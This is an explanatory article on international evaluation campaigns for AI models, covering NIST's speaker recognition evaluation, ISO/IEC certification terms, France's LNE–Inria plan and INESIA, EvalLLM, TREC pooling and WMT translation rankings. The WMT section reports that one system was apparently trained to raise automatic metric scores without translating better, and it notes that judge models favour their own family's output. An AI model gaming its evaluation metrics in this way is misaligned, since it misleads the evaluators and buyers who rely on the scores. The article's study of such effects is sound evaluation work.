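# International evaluation campaigns and public challenges for general-purpose AI models

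## What an evaluation campaign is and what it means to attest performance

An evaluation campaign is an organised, usually repeated event in which several artificial intelligence (AI) systems attempt the same tasks under common rules and an organiser scores the results. Speech recognition, machine translation, face recognition and robotics have a long history of such events. Two public measurement institutes, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and France's national metrology laboratory (LNE), have been especially active. Messina, Avrin and Ribeiro, who reviewed this work for the OECD, count hundreds of evaluations and campaigns at each.

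Most of those campaigns dealt with systems built for one job. A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, and companies build it into many products. The most familiar examples are large language models, which produce text in reply to a written prompt. LNE and the research institute Inria agreed in 2024 to run an international campaign that would certify the performance of such models. Whether any campaign can do that depends partly on what "certify" means. Testing laboratories use the word in a narrow sense that requires more than a good score.

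### From task to workshop

Avrin (2020) describes LNE's evaluation cycle in *Review of Challenge Initiatives*. The organiser prepares the evaluation tools, holds a dry run, then holds a first and a second campaign, following the same steps each time. NIST's Speaker Recognition Evaluation, which began in 1996 and had its latest edition in 2024, is a convenient example.

The organiser starts by defining the task. In the 2024 edition, NIST (2024) gave each system a sample of one person's voice and a second recording, and the system had to determine whether that person was present in the second recording. (Other tracks added faces and video.) NIST also fixed the scoring rule in advance:

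cost = P(miss) + β × P(false alarm)

Here P(miss) is the share of cases in which the system failed to detect a person who was present, and P(false alarm) is the share of the remaining cases in which the system reported the person anyway. NIST computed the cost with β = 99 and β = 199, then averaged the two results. The weights are high because NIST assumed that the person sought appears in only 1% or 0.5% of recordings, so even a low rate of false alarms could outnumber the correct detections. With β = 99, a system that misses 10% of targets and raises false alarms in 0.1% of the other cases has a cost of 0.10 + 99 × 0.001 = 0.199. A system that ignores the recordings and always answers "no" has a cost of 1.

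A campaign can fail if its task is loosely defined. Messina and colleagues give the example of Topic Detection and Tracking, a NIST series on news stories, which stopped after three rounds. Its central concepts were vague, and its goals were too ambitious for the technology of the time.

The organiser then needs inputs and, for each input, a reference, meaning the right answer, which human annotators usually supply. For the 2024 speaker evaluation, NIST used a new collection of phone calls and videos in Tunisian Arabic, French and English. Teams received development data from 20 of the speakers, with the answers, so that they could tune their systems under test conditions. They received the test data without answers. An organiser may first hold a dry run, in which trial data go through the whole process, to catch errors such as a faulty file format or a wrong reference before any result counts.

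During the test window, the teams run their systems on the test data. NIST sent the teams the data, and they uploaded their systems' outputs. They had to agree not to listen to the recordings and to process each case without using information from the others. Because the teams ran their systems on their own machines, NIST largely had to trust them to follow these rules. A short window gives teams less time to help their systems by hand. At EvalLLM2024 (2024), a French challenge for systems based on language models, participants had the test data for three days.

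The organiser then compares outputs with references. The metric can affect the result as much as the system does. Messina and colleagues report a machine translation success rate of about 35% under an automatic metric that accepts only one correct translation per sentence, and above 70% when human judges score the output.

The round ends with a workshop. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 teams from 26 sites took part in 2024. NIST required every team to send someone to the workshop to explain its system, and excluded absent teams from future editions. NIST (2024) also invited participants to give feedback there for the next evaluation. The analysis can go on much longer. Only preliminary results were ready in December 2024, and more than a year later *NIST SRE24 Deeper Analysis* (2026), a session at the Odyssey 2026 conference,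 was still calling for closer study of the data.

Organizers usually change an evaluation from one edition to the next. For the 2024 edition, NIST shortened some test recordings and added some with several speakers. Such changes keep a test useful as systems improve, but they also mean that a better score than last time does not by itself prove that a system is better.

### Benchmarks, leaderboards, audits and private tests

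A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Anyone who has the items can run it at any time. Benchmarks rest on the reasoning that if the test conditions stay constant, any difference in results must come from the systems (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025, *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*). A campaign normally uses one or more benchmarks and adds an organiser, a date, and rules on who may see what and when. *Evaluation campaigns* (Avrin, 2023) ties the comparison of systems to "a given time and place" and asks for objective scoring, repeatable measurements and reproducible experiments.

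Messina and colleagues compared eight NIST and LNE campaigns with 36 benchmarks. The campaigns used more realistic conditions, while the benchmarks more often had automatic scoring and exactly reproducible results. Eight campaigns is a small sample, but the trade-off is plausible because sponsors with a particular application in mind pay for many campaigns, and realistic conditions are hard to recreate exactly.

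A leaderboard is a public ranking by score that its operator updates as new results arrive. The systems on it need not be tested on the same date, and developers can often choose which version of a system to enter and when.

An audit has a different purpose. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), describes an auditor as gathering information about a product, process or organisation and judging how far it meets requirements set beforehand. The auditor may need only documents and interviews, with no test items. A private test involves running the product, but for one client, who usually decides whether anyone else sees the result.

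### Testing, attestation, certification, accreditation

Conformity assessment, the field the ISO/IEC vocabulary comes from, means demonstrating that something meets specified requirements. Testing, which is only one part of it, means determining a characteristic of an object by a set procedure. A test can produce a number without establishing whether the object meets any requirement.

Suppose a consumer magazine tests ten electric kettles for speed, noise, price and safety, and one scores 92 out of 100. The score shows how that kettle compares with the other nine, but if safety is worth 8 of the 100 points, the kettle may have failed every safety check. Now suppose a kettle must switch itself off within 20 seconds of the water boiling, in 100 boils out of 100. Whether the kettle meets this requirement doesn't depend on the other nine, and its score of 92 doesn't show whether it does.

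Suppose a laboratory does run the 100 boils. Someone still has to review whether the tests were adequate, decide whether the kettle meets R, and issue a statement that it does. That statement is the attestation, and its name depends on who issues it:

- The manufacturer is the first party, and its attestation is a declaration.
- A shop chain that wants to stock the kettle has an interest in using the result, which makes it a second party. ISO/IEC 17000 has no special term for its attestation.
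- A third party is independent of the manufacturer and has no such interest as a user. Its attestation is a certification.

Accreditation is one level up: a third party attests that the laboratory or certifier is itself competent, impartial and consistent in its work.

Under these definitions, a consultant whom the manufacturer hires and controls is still doing first-party work, even with a separate name and office. The examples of second parties include regulators who enforce consumer protection law, so a government tester is not automatically a third party. An attestation is not in itself a legal guarantee.

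By these definitions, NIST's speaker evaluation only tests systems. NIST sets no performance threshold that a system must meet. It forbids teams to advertise their standing or claim its endorsement, omits their names from its summary charts, and does not allow anyone to present its report as an official finding of NIST or the US government. To certify performance, a campaign would need a stated requirement, a decision on whether each system meets it, and a body willing to vouch for the result.

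### What laboratories and certifiers must do

Testing laboratories work to ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017). A laboratory must keep looking for threats to its impartiality, such as those from its ownership, finances, contracts or staff, and must be able to show how it removes or reduces each one. It must also document the competence required for every function that affects the results. The standard also covers validating methods and evaluating measurement uncertainty. The laboratory must keep the client's information confidential unless the client publishes it or agrees to its release, or the law requires disclosure. This rule suits private tests, but a public campaign has to decide in advance what it will publish.

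Certifiers work to ISO/IEC 17065, *Conformity assessment* (2012). No part of a certifier's legal entity may design, make, distribute or maintain the certified product, or advise the client on doing so. The certificate identifies the product and lists the standards it meets, with their dates. The client must inform the certifier without delay of any change to the product that may affect its conformity. Certification schemes can also include surveillance, in which the certifier repeats its checks to keep the certificate valid.

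In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories measure the same or similar items, whereas in a campaign one organiser measures several systems. When the purpose is to judge the laboratories, the comparison is called proficiency testing. Its organisers follow ISO/IEC 17043, *Conformity assessment* (2023), which covers the statistical design, the values treated as correct, and checks that the items are uniform and stable. If two competent laboratories get different results for the same item, the method or one of the laboratories has a problem that a laboratory working alone could easily miss.

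### How much of a score is chance

Even a flawless laboratory tests on a limited number of items. Suppose a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly. If the questions are independent draws from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, is

SE = √(p(1−p)/n)

If a model gets 92% of 500 questions right, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 89.6% to 94.4%.

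Suppose requirement R is "at least 90% of such questions". The measured score is above 90, but the interval reaches below it. Whether the model passes depends on how measurement uncertainty is taken into account in a statement of conformity, which ISO/IEC 17025 calls the decision rule. The model passes if only the measured score has to reach 90, but fails if the whole interval has to lie above 90. A certifier should therefore fix the rule before seeing the results. With 2,000 questions and the same 92% score, the standard error would halve and the model would pass under either rule.

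The formula covers only the chance involved in the choice of questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, use more elaborate statistical models that also estimate how difficult each item is. They test the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and find that it often measures the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. Statistical methods like these cannot correct for a test that measures the wrong thing.

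### Why general-purpose models are harder to certify

A speaker-recognition system performs a single task that NIST could define in one sentence, and a requirement such as "a cost below 0.2 on telephone speech" would be easy to state. The test conditions would still limit what a certificate meant. For example, Messina and colleagues put face recognition above 99%, but the faces in REPERE, the LNE campaign they cite, came from well-lit, well-composed television footage.

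A general-purpose model has no single intended task. One customer uses it to summarise contracts and another to write software. The certifier therefore has to pick some tasks and then justify any claim that goes beyond them. Much of the difficulty is in establishing construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

A kettle's design may stay the same for years, but a developer can change an online model from one day to the next without customers noticing. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to identify the model by name and version, and to record how they accessed it, its settings, the tools it had and its budget of text or queries. Without those details, a certificate would not identify what the certifier had tested.

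The details of an evaluation, including elicitation, alter the score. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to grade all models by the same criteria but lets the prompts depend on the purpose of the evaluation. A single fixed prompt may suit one model and hinder another, even though it looks fair. If evaluators tailor the prompts, the score partly reflects their skill and effort, and they may fit the prompts too closely to the test. The choice is awkward for a campaign, which by definition has common rules, and I doubt that one approach can serve both a ranking and a certificate.

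Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants, in a model's training data. NIST could largely rule it out in the main condition of its speaker evaluation because it listed the speech data that teams were allowed to train on. Organisers cannot impose such a list on a general-purpose model already trained on a vast amount of text, but they can keep the test items secret. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a NIST programme that does this.

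A script can grade a speaker-recognition system by comparing its numerical output with the reference, but a contract summary has no single right answer. Evaluators therefore often use a judge model, a language model that grades other models' answers. Carro and colleagues advise against using a judge from the same family as the model under test, since models tend to favour their own output. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated grades against human ones on a representative sample of answers.

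## France's plan for a recurring international campaign

LNE and Inria, France's national research institute for computer science, signed their framework agreement on 23 May 2024. President Emmanuel Macron had just presented a package of AI policies to coincide with the Viva Technology trade fair in Paris. The government's press release of 22 May, *L'IA comme un accélérateur et un différentiateur d'innovation* (info.gouv.fr, 2024), listed a programme on evaluating advanced AI and a "Grand challenge" on general-purpose AI.

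LNE's *AI* (2024), the laboratory's announcement of the agreement, gives three objectives:

- to steer research towards security risks and towards methods, protocols and metrics for evaluating general-purpose models
- to develop new tests and offer test facilities to companies and public bodies, with priority for uses covered by the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence
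- to organise a recurring international campaign that would "certify the performance" of general-purpose models, using two kinds of task, "generic" and "specific".

The announcement gives no tasks, minimum score or date. "Generic" presumably refers to broad abilities such as summarising a text, and "specific" to narrow jobs such as finding drug names in medical records.

Stéphane Jourdain, who heads a testing division at LNE, said in an interview with DirectIndustry, *France's Plans for AI Evaluation* (2024), that the campaign would include a generative AI challenge. Macron had announced an "AI Olympics" that week, in which LNE and Inria would give participants training data, test data, metrics and protocols. Training data are useful to teams that build or adapt a system for the task, but a company that enters a finished general-purpose model has little need for them. A contest between teams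 and a test of models already on the market would probably need different rules, and neither LNE nor the government explained how one event would combine them.

Jourdain expected LNE and Inria to have set up their joint structure by that summer. He also wanted progress on organising the first evaluation before the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025.

### "Certify" or "attest"

LNE's English announcement uses the word "certify", but on the day of the signing Jourdain described the campaign as one "to attest to the performance" of the models. If "attest" translates the French *attester*, the promise may be weaker than it looks in English, because in everyday French *attester* can mean simply "to vouch for".

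In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, LNE would be certifying a model if, as a third party, it stated that the model met a published requirement. The plan that LNE and Inria described in 2024 contains no requirement, so it amounts to testing models and publishing the results.

Certification would require a criterion such as "On 1,000 questions about French administrative documents, at least 95% of the model's answers are correct." Under the stricter decision rule, which requires the whole confidence interval to be above the threshold, a model would have to answer about 96.3% of the questions correctly to pass. Someone would also have to justify the choice of 95%, which is harder than calculating the margin.

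In slides on AI metrology, Agnès Delaborde of LNE lists estimating performance and assessing conformity as separate tasks. She also divides performance into many kinds, including reliability, responsiveness, energy use and ease of use, so a certificate of "performance" would have to name the kind it covered. When DirectIndustry asked Jourdain whether LNE certified AI systems or only evaluated them, he said that everyone wanted to reach certification but that LNE had not reached it yet. He added that standards define the test methods for physical products and that AI evaluation had no equivalent.

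LNE sells one AI certification, established in 2021, which covers how a company works. LNE says the requirements apply to the design, development, evaluation and maintenance in service of any function based on machine learning. An auditor might check that the company kept its training data separate from its test data. Jourdain acknowledged that the certificate does not imply that the AI is effective, safe or ethical.

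### What a metrology laboratory brings

LNE has practised metrology, the science of measurement, since 1901. The state inspection report *Inspection du Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE)* (de Mercey and Pillet, 2025) describes a public body with nearly 600 staff and about 5,000 clients. It coordinates France's network of ten metrology laboratories and has certified products for more than four decades. Its largest contract, worth €2 million a year, is with the Interior Ministry for checking breathalysers.

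LNE is used to instruments such as breathalysers, which measure a defined quantity, alcohol concentration. A laboratory can prepare a sample of known concentration, and regulations limit how far the instrument's reading may differ from the true value. For language models, nobody has agreed on a unit for the ability to summarise a contract, or on how much error is acceptable.

LNE has evaluated AI systems since 2008. By February 2025, LNE (2025) counted more than 1,500 evaluations in language processing, image processing and robotics. One public example is REPERE, its campaign on television footage. LNE also lists voice assistants, video protection systems, air traffic management and medical devices among the products it has assessed. The total does not separate campaigns from private tests, so it is better evidence of experience in measuring AI than in running international events.

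LNE does much of its work for individual clients. In a service offered through agrifoodTEF, a European testing network for agricultural and food technology, it adapts the dataset, procedure and metrics to the customer's needs and delivers a detailed report. agrifoodTEF's *Evaluation of AI solutions performance based on testing datasets* presents the report as useful to developers who want to improve a system and to businesses that need to demonstrate compliance. In a campaign, the organiser instead has to fix one procedure for all participants, including those it doesn't suit.

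Some of LNE's practices would carry over well to the campaign. Jourdain said that his teams usually acquire new test data, because a client's data may be biased, deliberately or not. They can test a system without seeing its code, by feeding it inputs and examining the outputs. If the client explains how the system works, they will diagnose a fault, but they do not tell the client how to fix it, which matters for a body that might later certify the product.

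But new data are expensive. For robots meant to reduce pesticide use, LNE needed thousands of close-up photographs of small patches of land, and an agronomist had to mark the weeds. Jourdain warned that data from publicly funded European projects could be out of date within six months. The organiser of a recurring campaign would have to pay for such work repeatedly, with different experts for each specialised task.

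Among LNE's test facilities, only LEIA Simulation does the kind of testing that a language model needs. Launched in 2023, it tests AI as software, by feeding it data and analysing the results. LEIA Immersion, which opened on 14 May 2024 and cost around €1.5 million, tracks the movements of robots in projected surroundings such as hospitals and vineyards. LNE planned a further platform, LEIA Action, with physical stairs, interiors and changing light. To test the largest language models, the organiser would also need either a great deal of computing power or access through the developer.

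It is also unclear who would pay for the campaign. About 80% of LNE's income comes from its own resources, mostly commercial work, and its managers steer each activity by its profit margin. De Mercey and Pillet describe its AI activity as "at the crossroads", with active research but slow commercial returns. They also report that state support for French metrology had fallen in real terms and that the government had announced a further cut for 2025. A public campaign with free results brings in no obvious revenue, so it would need a dedicated grant or entry fees, and fees would make the organiser dependent on the companies it tests.

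### INESIA

On 31 January 2025 the government launched INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, which brought together LNE, Inria, the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, and PEReN, a government centre of technical expertise on regulating digital platforms. The prime minister's General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise jointly steer the institute.

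INESIA has no legal personality. Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, explained in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that the government had created no new entity, only a common strategy for the existing ones. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifiers, requires a certifier to be a legal entity or a defined part of one, so that somebody is legally responsible for the certificate. INESIA could therefore coordinate a certifying campaign, but LNE or another member would have to sign the certificates.

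At the launch, LNE gave the institute three missions: evaluating the reliability and performance of models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. Le Voyer wanted INESIA to have a broader role, covering any AI system that the AI Act regulates, not only the most advanced models, and supplying metrics and protocols for the act's requirements, such as those on robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. He also expected it to compare systems and create new benchmarks where necessary.

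He announced one such comparison, a leaderboard of language models in French. Inria was preparing it with LNE, GENCI (which provides supercomputing for French research), the model-sharing company Hugging Face and the government's AI coordination office. One benchmark would use questions based on the *baccalauréat*, the French school-leaving exam. The leaderboard was the closest that INESIA's early plans came to the comparison promised in 2024, but a leaderboard has no common test date and does not certify models.

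### What the partners had delivered by December 2026

There is no sign that LNE and Inria had held an edition of the campaign, or set a date for one, by early December 2026, two and a half years after they signed the agreement. There has been more progress on the agreement's other two objectives.

In September 2026 Inria launched *Évaluation de l'IA*, a €13.5 million research programme to evaluate the security and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) places it within France 2030, the state investment plan that also supports INESIA. The 2024 agreement had provided for a programme of almost the same name. If the programme produces test methods that specialists accept, it could supply part of what Jourdain found missing.

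INESIA published its first work on 7 December 2026, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). At a scientific day that Monday, the institute presented work in four areas: cybersecurity, AI agents, sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry, and the manipulation of information (ANSSI, *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*). In cybersecurity, for example, the researchers measure how much a model can help attack a computer system. ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on that subject. France has also taken part in joint tests with other countries' institutes.

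On the same day, ANSSI, Inria, PEReN and the data protection authority CNIL released the first version of PANAME, a free, open-source library. *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (Lausson, 2026) describes it as a tool for checking whether a model has retained personal data. This fits the agreement's aim of giving companies and public bodies new tests. LNE, the partner with the certification business, published neither the library nor the cybersecurity report.

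The stated purpose of INESIA's work is to adapt the state's response to national security risks. Such work can be valuable without producing a ranking or certificate, and testers may have good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker. For 2027, ANSSI lists stronger evaluation methods, home-grown expertise in adversarial testing, work on diagnosing incidents, and closer ties with French evaluators and foreign institutes. It does not list a certifying campaign. The partners may still intend to hold one, but it no longer appears to be a priority.

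### EvalLLM, the nearest working example

France has a recurring public challenge for language models, EvalLLM, which developed separately from the LNE–Inria agreement. It is a research workshop with challenges attached and has run every year since 2024. AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency, organised the 2025 edition and co-organised the 2026 edition with a group from the French research network on language processing. The organisers' main criticism of existing benchmarks is that they centre on English and English-speaking culture.

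In a paper for the 2024 edition, *Vers une conceptualisation du micro-benchmarking pour l'évaluation des LLM*, Babonnaud (2024) argues that a benchmark can hardly be valid when the task it is meant to represent is too general, and that most current benchmarks have this problem. He proposes "micro-benchmarks" for narrower applications. For the LNE–Inria plan, his argument implies that the "specific" tasks in the 2024 agreement are much better candidates for certification than the "generic" ones.

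The EvalLLM challenges have been limited to specific tasks. *Actes de l'atelier Évaluation des modèles génératifs (LLM) et challenge 2025 (EvalLLM)* (Bechet, Chifu and colleagues, 2025) includes the organisers' account of two challenges. In one, systems had to find named entities and events in French health texts. Participants received only the annotators' instructions and a few annotated documents (a "few-shot" set-up). They could use language models or other techniques, so that the results would show whether language models were the better choice.

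Organisers usually score this kind of task by comparing the system's annotations with those of human experts. Suppose the experts mark 100 disease names and a system marks 90, of which 72 are right. Its precision, the share of its answers that are correct, is 72/90, or 80%. Its recall, the share of the experts' answers that it found, is 72/100, or 72%. A hospital that needs to find every diagnosis would care more about recall, which is one reason a single pass mark is hard to set even for a narrow task.

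The other 2025 challenge was about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on specialised material. The subject was defence, which has many acronyms and technical terms. AMIAD wanted to identify the best techniques and settings and to measure the costs and the effect of the data, so the challenge was more a study of adaptation methods than a ranking of models.

In 2026 the challenges moved on to two new tasks (AMIAD, 2026). One was medical entity linking, again few-shot, in which a system matches a term in a text to the right entry in a reference list. For example, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" should lead to the same entry. The other covered retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and writes an answer based on what it finds, and attribution, which means identifying the sources that support the answer.

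The organisers' overviews of 2025 and 2026 do not give the number of teams. The roughly twenty accepted submissions mentioned in the 2025 proceedings are workshop papers, not challenge entries. LNE has played a small part. It had nobody on the scientific or organising committee in 2025, and in 2026 two of its staff, Guillaume Bernard and Olivier Galibert, sat on the scientific committee but not the organising one. Inria researchers served on the committees in both years.

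These events are useful because they offer new tasks in a language that most benchmarks neglect, but they are still far from the 2024 plan. The workshop's research community is largely French, and the major model developers don't have to take part. Teams also enter whole systems rather than models alone, so two teams could use the same language model and get different scores because one wrote better prompts or built a better search tool. A buyer could learn little about the model itself from the score. AMIAD also describes no pass mark or statement of conformity, so winning an EvalLLM challenge does not earn a certificate in the ISO/IEC sense.

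## Research competitions in search and translation: TREC and WMT

Researchers call a challenge like EvalLLM's a shared task. Two much older competitions work the same way. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by NIST, has compared search systems since 1992. WMT, a yearly conference that began as a machine translation workshop in 2006, compares translation systems. General-purpose language models now compete in both, and some organisers and entrants also use them as judges. The organisers of both have therefore already met difficulties that an LNE–Inria campaign would face.

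### From Cranfield to TREC

Cyril Cleverdon's Cranfield collection, from the 1960s, was perhaps the earliest dataset for measuring how well a search method worked. It contained 1,400 abstracts from aerospace engineering journals and 200 queries, according to Soboroff's NIST presentation *Shared Data and Community Evaluations*. Cleverdon compared several fixed vocabularies with the words of the abstracts themselves to find the best way to index the articles.

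Researchers continued to use his design, called a test collection, after they had moved on from that question. It has three parts: a set of documents, a set of topics that each state what someone wants to know, and relevance judgments, which record the documents a system should find for each topic. Anyone with the collection can score a new search method without recruiting users.

Other organisations built their own collections up to the 1980s, each with its own quirks, and some researchers began to doubt that the approach had a future. In 1991 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency asked NIST for help, and the first TREC followed a year later. TREC's stated goals include encouraging research on large collections and moving technology from the laboratory into commercial products faster.

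### Pooling

*Test Collections*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, describes the steps of TREC's original main task. NIST's assessors write 50 new topics, and NIST releases them with the guidelines. Each team searches the collection with its own system and returns a run, which lists the system's top 1,000 documents for every topic, best first. The assessors then judge which documents are relevant, and NIST scores all the runs against those judgments.

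Assessors cannot read a whole collection 50 times, once for each topic, so TREC uses pooling. For each topic, the organisers take the top 100 documents from each run and remove the duplicates, and the assessors read only the remaining documents. With 40 runs, a pool could hold up to 4,000 documents, but it usually holds far fewer because the systems find many of the same ones. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) estimates that six contractors need two to four weeks to judge the documents for a typical track (TREC's term for a search task).

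Suppose one topic asks how road salt damages bridges, and the pool takes only the top three documents from each run.

| System | Its top three documents | Contributed to the pool? |
|---|---|---|
| A | D1, D2, D3 | Yes |
| B | D2, D4, D5 | Yes |
| C | D2, D6, D7 | No |

The pool contains D1 to D5. The assessor finds D1, D2 and D4 relevant, so A and B each have two relevant documents in their top three, a precision of 67%. A year later, System C returns D2, D6 and D7 as its top three. D6 and D7 are both relevant, but no assessor has read them, and the usual scoring rule counts unread documents as irrelevant. C therefore scores 33% and ranks last, although its true precision of 100% is the highest of the three.

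If C had contributed, the assessor would also have read D6 and D7, and C would have scored 100%. A's precision would have stayed the same, but its recall would have dropped from two of three known relevant documents to two of five.

The error is small if C mostly finds the same documents as earlier systems. It can be larger for a system built on a new technique, which may be good at finding relevant documents that the others missed. A developer who tests a new model on an old TREC collection therefore risks getting too low a score, a risk that contributors to the original pool did not face.

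TREC's tasks now go well beyond producing ranked lists. In the 2026 track on retrieval-augmented generation, each system had to write cited reports of up to 1,024 words on 119 topics, using a collection of about 563 million documents. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes the track from a participating team's perspective. NIST's official evaluation covered 42 of the topics, in two batches. One measure was coverage, the share of "nuggets" (pieces of information a good answer should contain) that appear in the report. People also compared some of the reports side by side.

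### How WMT tests translation

WMT relies on people to grade the translated text itself because translations, unlike search results, can't be scored against a list of relevant documents. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) gives a full account of the 2025 edition.

The organisers first gathered the most recent source texts they could, so that the models were less likely to have seen them in training. The English material included opinion articles from February 2025, social media threads from March and April, and an amateur story published in April. The two Japanese stories were older, from 1938 and 1942, but had only recently appeared on the website the organisers used. For news, speech and social media, the organisers used a model to predict how hard each text was to translate, and kept the hardest. Professional agencies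 then produced human translations for most language pairs.

Teams could enter a constrained or an unconstrained track. A constrained system could have at most 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and its developers had to release it openly. Unconstrained systems had neither restriction. The organisers compared constrained systems with one another, and unconstrained systems with the whole field.

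Many commercial language models took part without any action by their developers. Of the 60 systems in 2025, teams submitted 36 and the organisers added 24, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The organisers sent the test texts to each model's online interface during the submission period. They estimated that running the main test on 14 of the language models cost about $411 in total, including $251 for Gemini. A national campaign could therefore include the leading models cheaply and without their developers' consent.

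Fair conditions were harder to achieve. One script sent every added model a whole document at a time, with the same basic instruction and no examples. If the translation lost the paragraph breaks, the script sent the paragraphs one by one. GPT-4.1 translated 97% of documents whole, while the small Llama-3.1-8B translated only 27% that way. The organisers acknowledge that the generic prompt may have disadvantaged models tuned to particular translation instructions. They also left Gemini's "thinking" mode on but switched off the equivalent in Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model, to prevent errors in collecting its output. They don't know how much this helped Gemini.

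For 14 of the 16 language pairs with human evaluation, annotators marked each error in a passage as minor or major and then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. For the other two pairs, professional translators classified the errors, and a formula converted them into a score. The organisers ranked the systems by average score but treated two adjacent systems as tied unless a statistical test on the same passages found a significant difference between them. For example, three English-to-Ukrainian systems with averages of 90.3, 90.0 and 89.5 shared ranks 1 to 3.

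People could not grade everything. The organisers therefore computed an automatic ranking first, in most languages from five scorers: two judge models and three smaller models trained to imitate human ratings. They rescaled each scorer's results as

z = (score − median score) / (best score − 25th percentile)

and averaged the z values. If the median system scores 80, the best 90 and the system at the 25th percentile 60, a system with 85 gets (85 − 80)/(90 − 60) ≈ 0.17. Dividing by the gap to the 25th percentile, and not to the worst score, stops one broken system from squeezing the others together.

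The organisers used this ranking to choose which systems the annotators would judge. They took the eight best constrained systems, then filled the remaining places in order of automatic rank, usually up to 18 systems per language pair. As with a TREC pool, a good system that the first filter missed received no human evaluation.

### People and metrics disagree

In WMT's 2025 automatic ranking, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a constrained system with 7 billion parameters, came first in all of the 16 human-evaluated language pairs except English to Bhojpuri. Gemini 2.5 Pro won the human ranking, where it beat or tied with every other machine system in 14 of the 16 pairs.

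The table gives human scores for five of the pairs, with ranks in brackets. Shy-hunyuan-MT was first in the automatic ranking for all five.

| From English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 87.1 (2) | 88.7 (1) | 80.8 (7–9) | 84.5 (3–4) |
| Chinese | 88.2 (2–4) | 83.8 (6–11) | 84.0 (5–10) | 82.1 (11–13) |
| Japanese | 79.9 (8–12) | 85.8 (2–4) | 83.7 (5–6) | 89.2 (1) |
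| Estonian | 70.3 (5–6) | 78.8 (2) | 72.2 (3–4) | 83.1 (1) |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 (11–16) | 60.6 (4) | 77.0 (2) | 78.5 (1) |

In the extreme case, Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and official documents, instead of the Egyptian dialect. Annotators marked this down heavily. Several of the automatic scorers do not take the target language as an input, so they can easily miss the mistake.

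In the other languages, the likely cause is that the developers rewarded Shy-hunyuan-MT during training for scoring well on two automatic metrics closely related to those in WMT's ranking. A system can learn to raise such scores without producing better translations for the reader. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), the organisers had warned that the automatic results might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own candidate translations. The annotators still placed Shy-hunyuan-MT first among the constrained entries for 10 language pairs.

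Human grades are also flawed. When all of a language's annotators graded the same passages, the correlation between their scores ranged from 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic to 0.23 for Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai. In Serbian, some annotators marked whole passages as wrong only because they were in Latin script instead of Cyrillic. A translation researcher regraded 40 documents from nine of the Serbian translations and concluded that the official scores were probably too high for Claude 4 and too low for the human translator. Gemini scored higher than the human translation in both rounds of grading.

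WMT reduced its dependence on metrics for the next edition, held in Budapest in November 2026 and covering 23 language pairs. WMT (2026) announced that people would judge every entry except obviously broken ones, and that it would release no preliminary automatic ranking. To keep the cost down, WMT planned to show annotators output from the weaker systems less often as the evaluation went on. Each text also came with instructions, such as a glossary to follow or computer code to leave intact, and ignoring them counted as an error.

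Ten of the language pairs had no human reference translation. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to create substitutes. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, and automatic scorers helped choose the best version of each. A language detector flagged 154 of the chosen texts as the wrong language, though nine were false alarms involving Indonesian. Of the 198 texts meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The researchers fixed the problem by penalizing output in the wrong language. In the 2026 human scores, the substitutes matched the strongest entrants where the selection had kept a leading commercial model's translation, and scored up to 17 points lower where it had not.

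Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to grade the 2026 entries before the human scores were available. Machine translations that people had corrected came first, with an average rank of 1.3. Translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3, behind GPT-5.5 at 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.5. The corrected versions may have been more polished, or the judge model may give higher scores to text that stays close to machine output. Kim and colleagues say that only human judgments could settle which explanation is right. Their ranking is unofficial, and after what happened in 2025 it is a poor guide to who won.

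### The dispute over model-made relevance judgments

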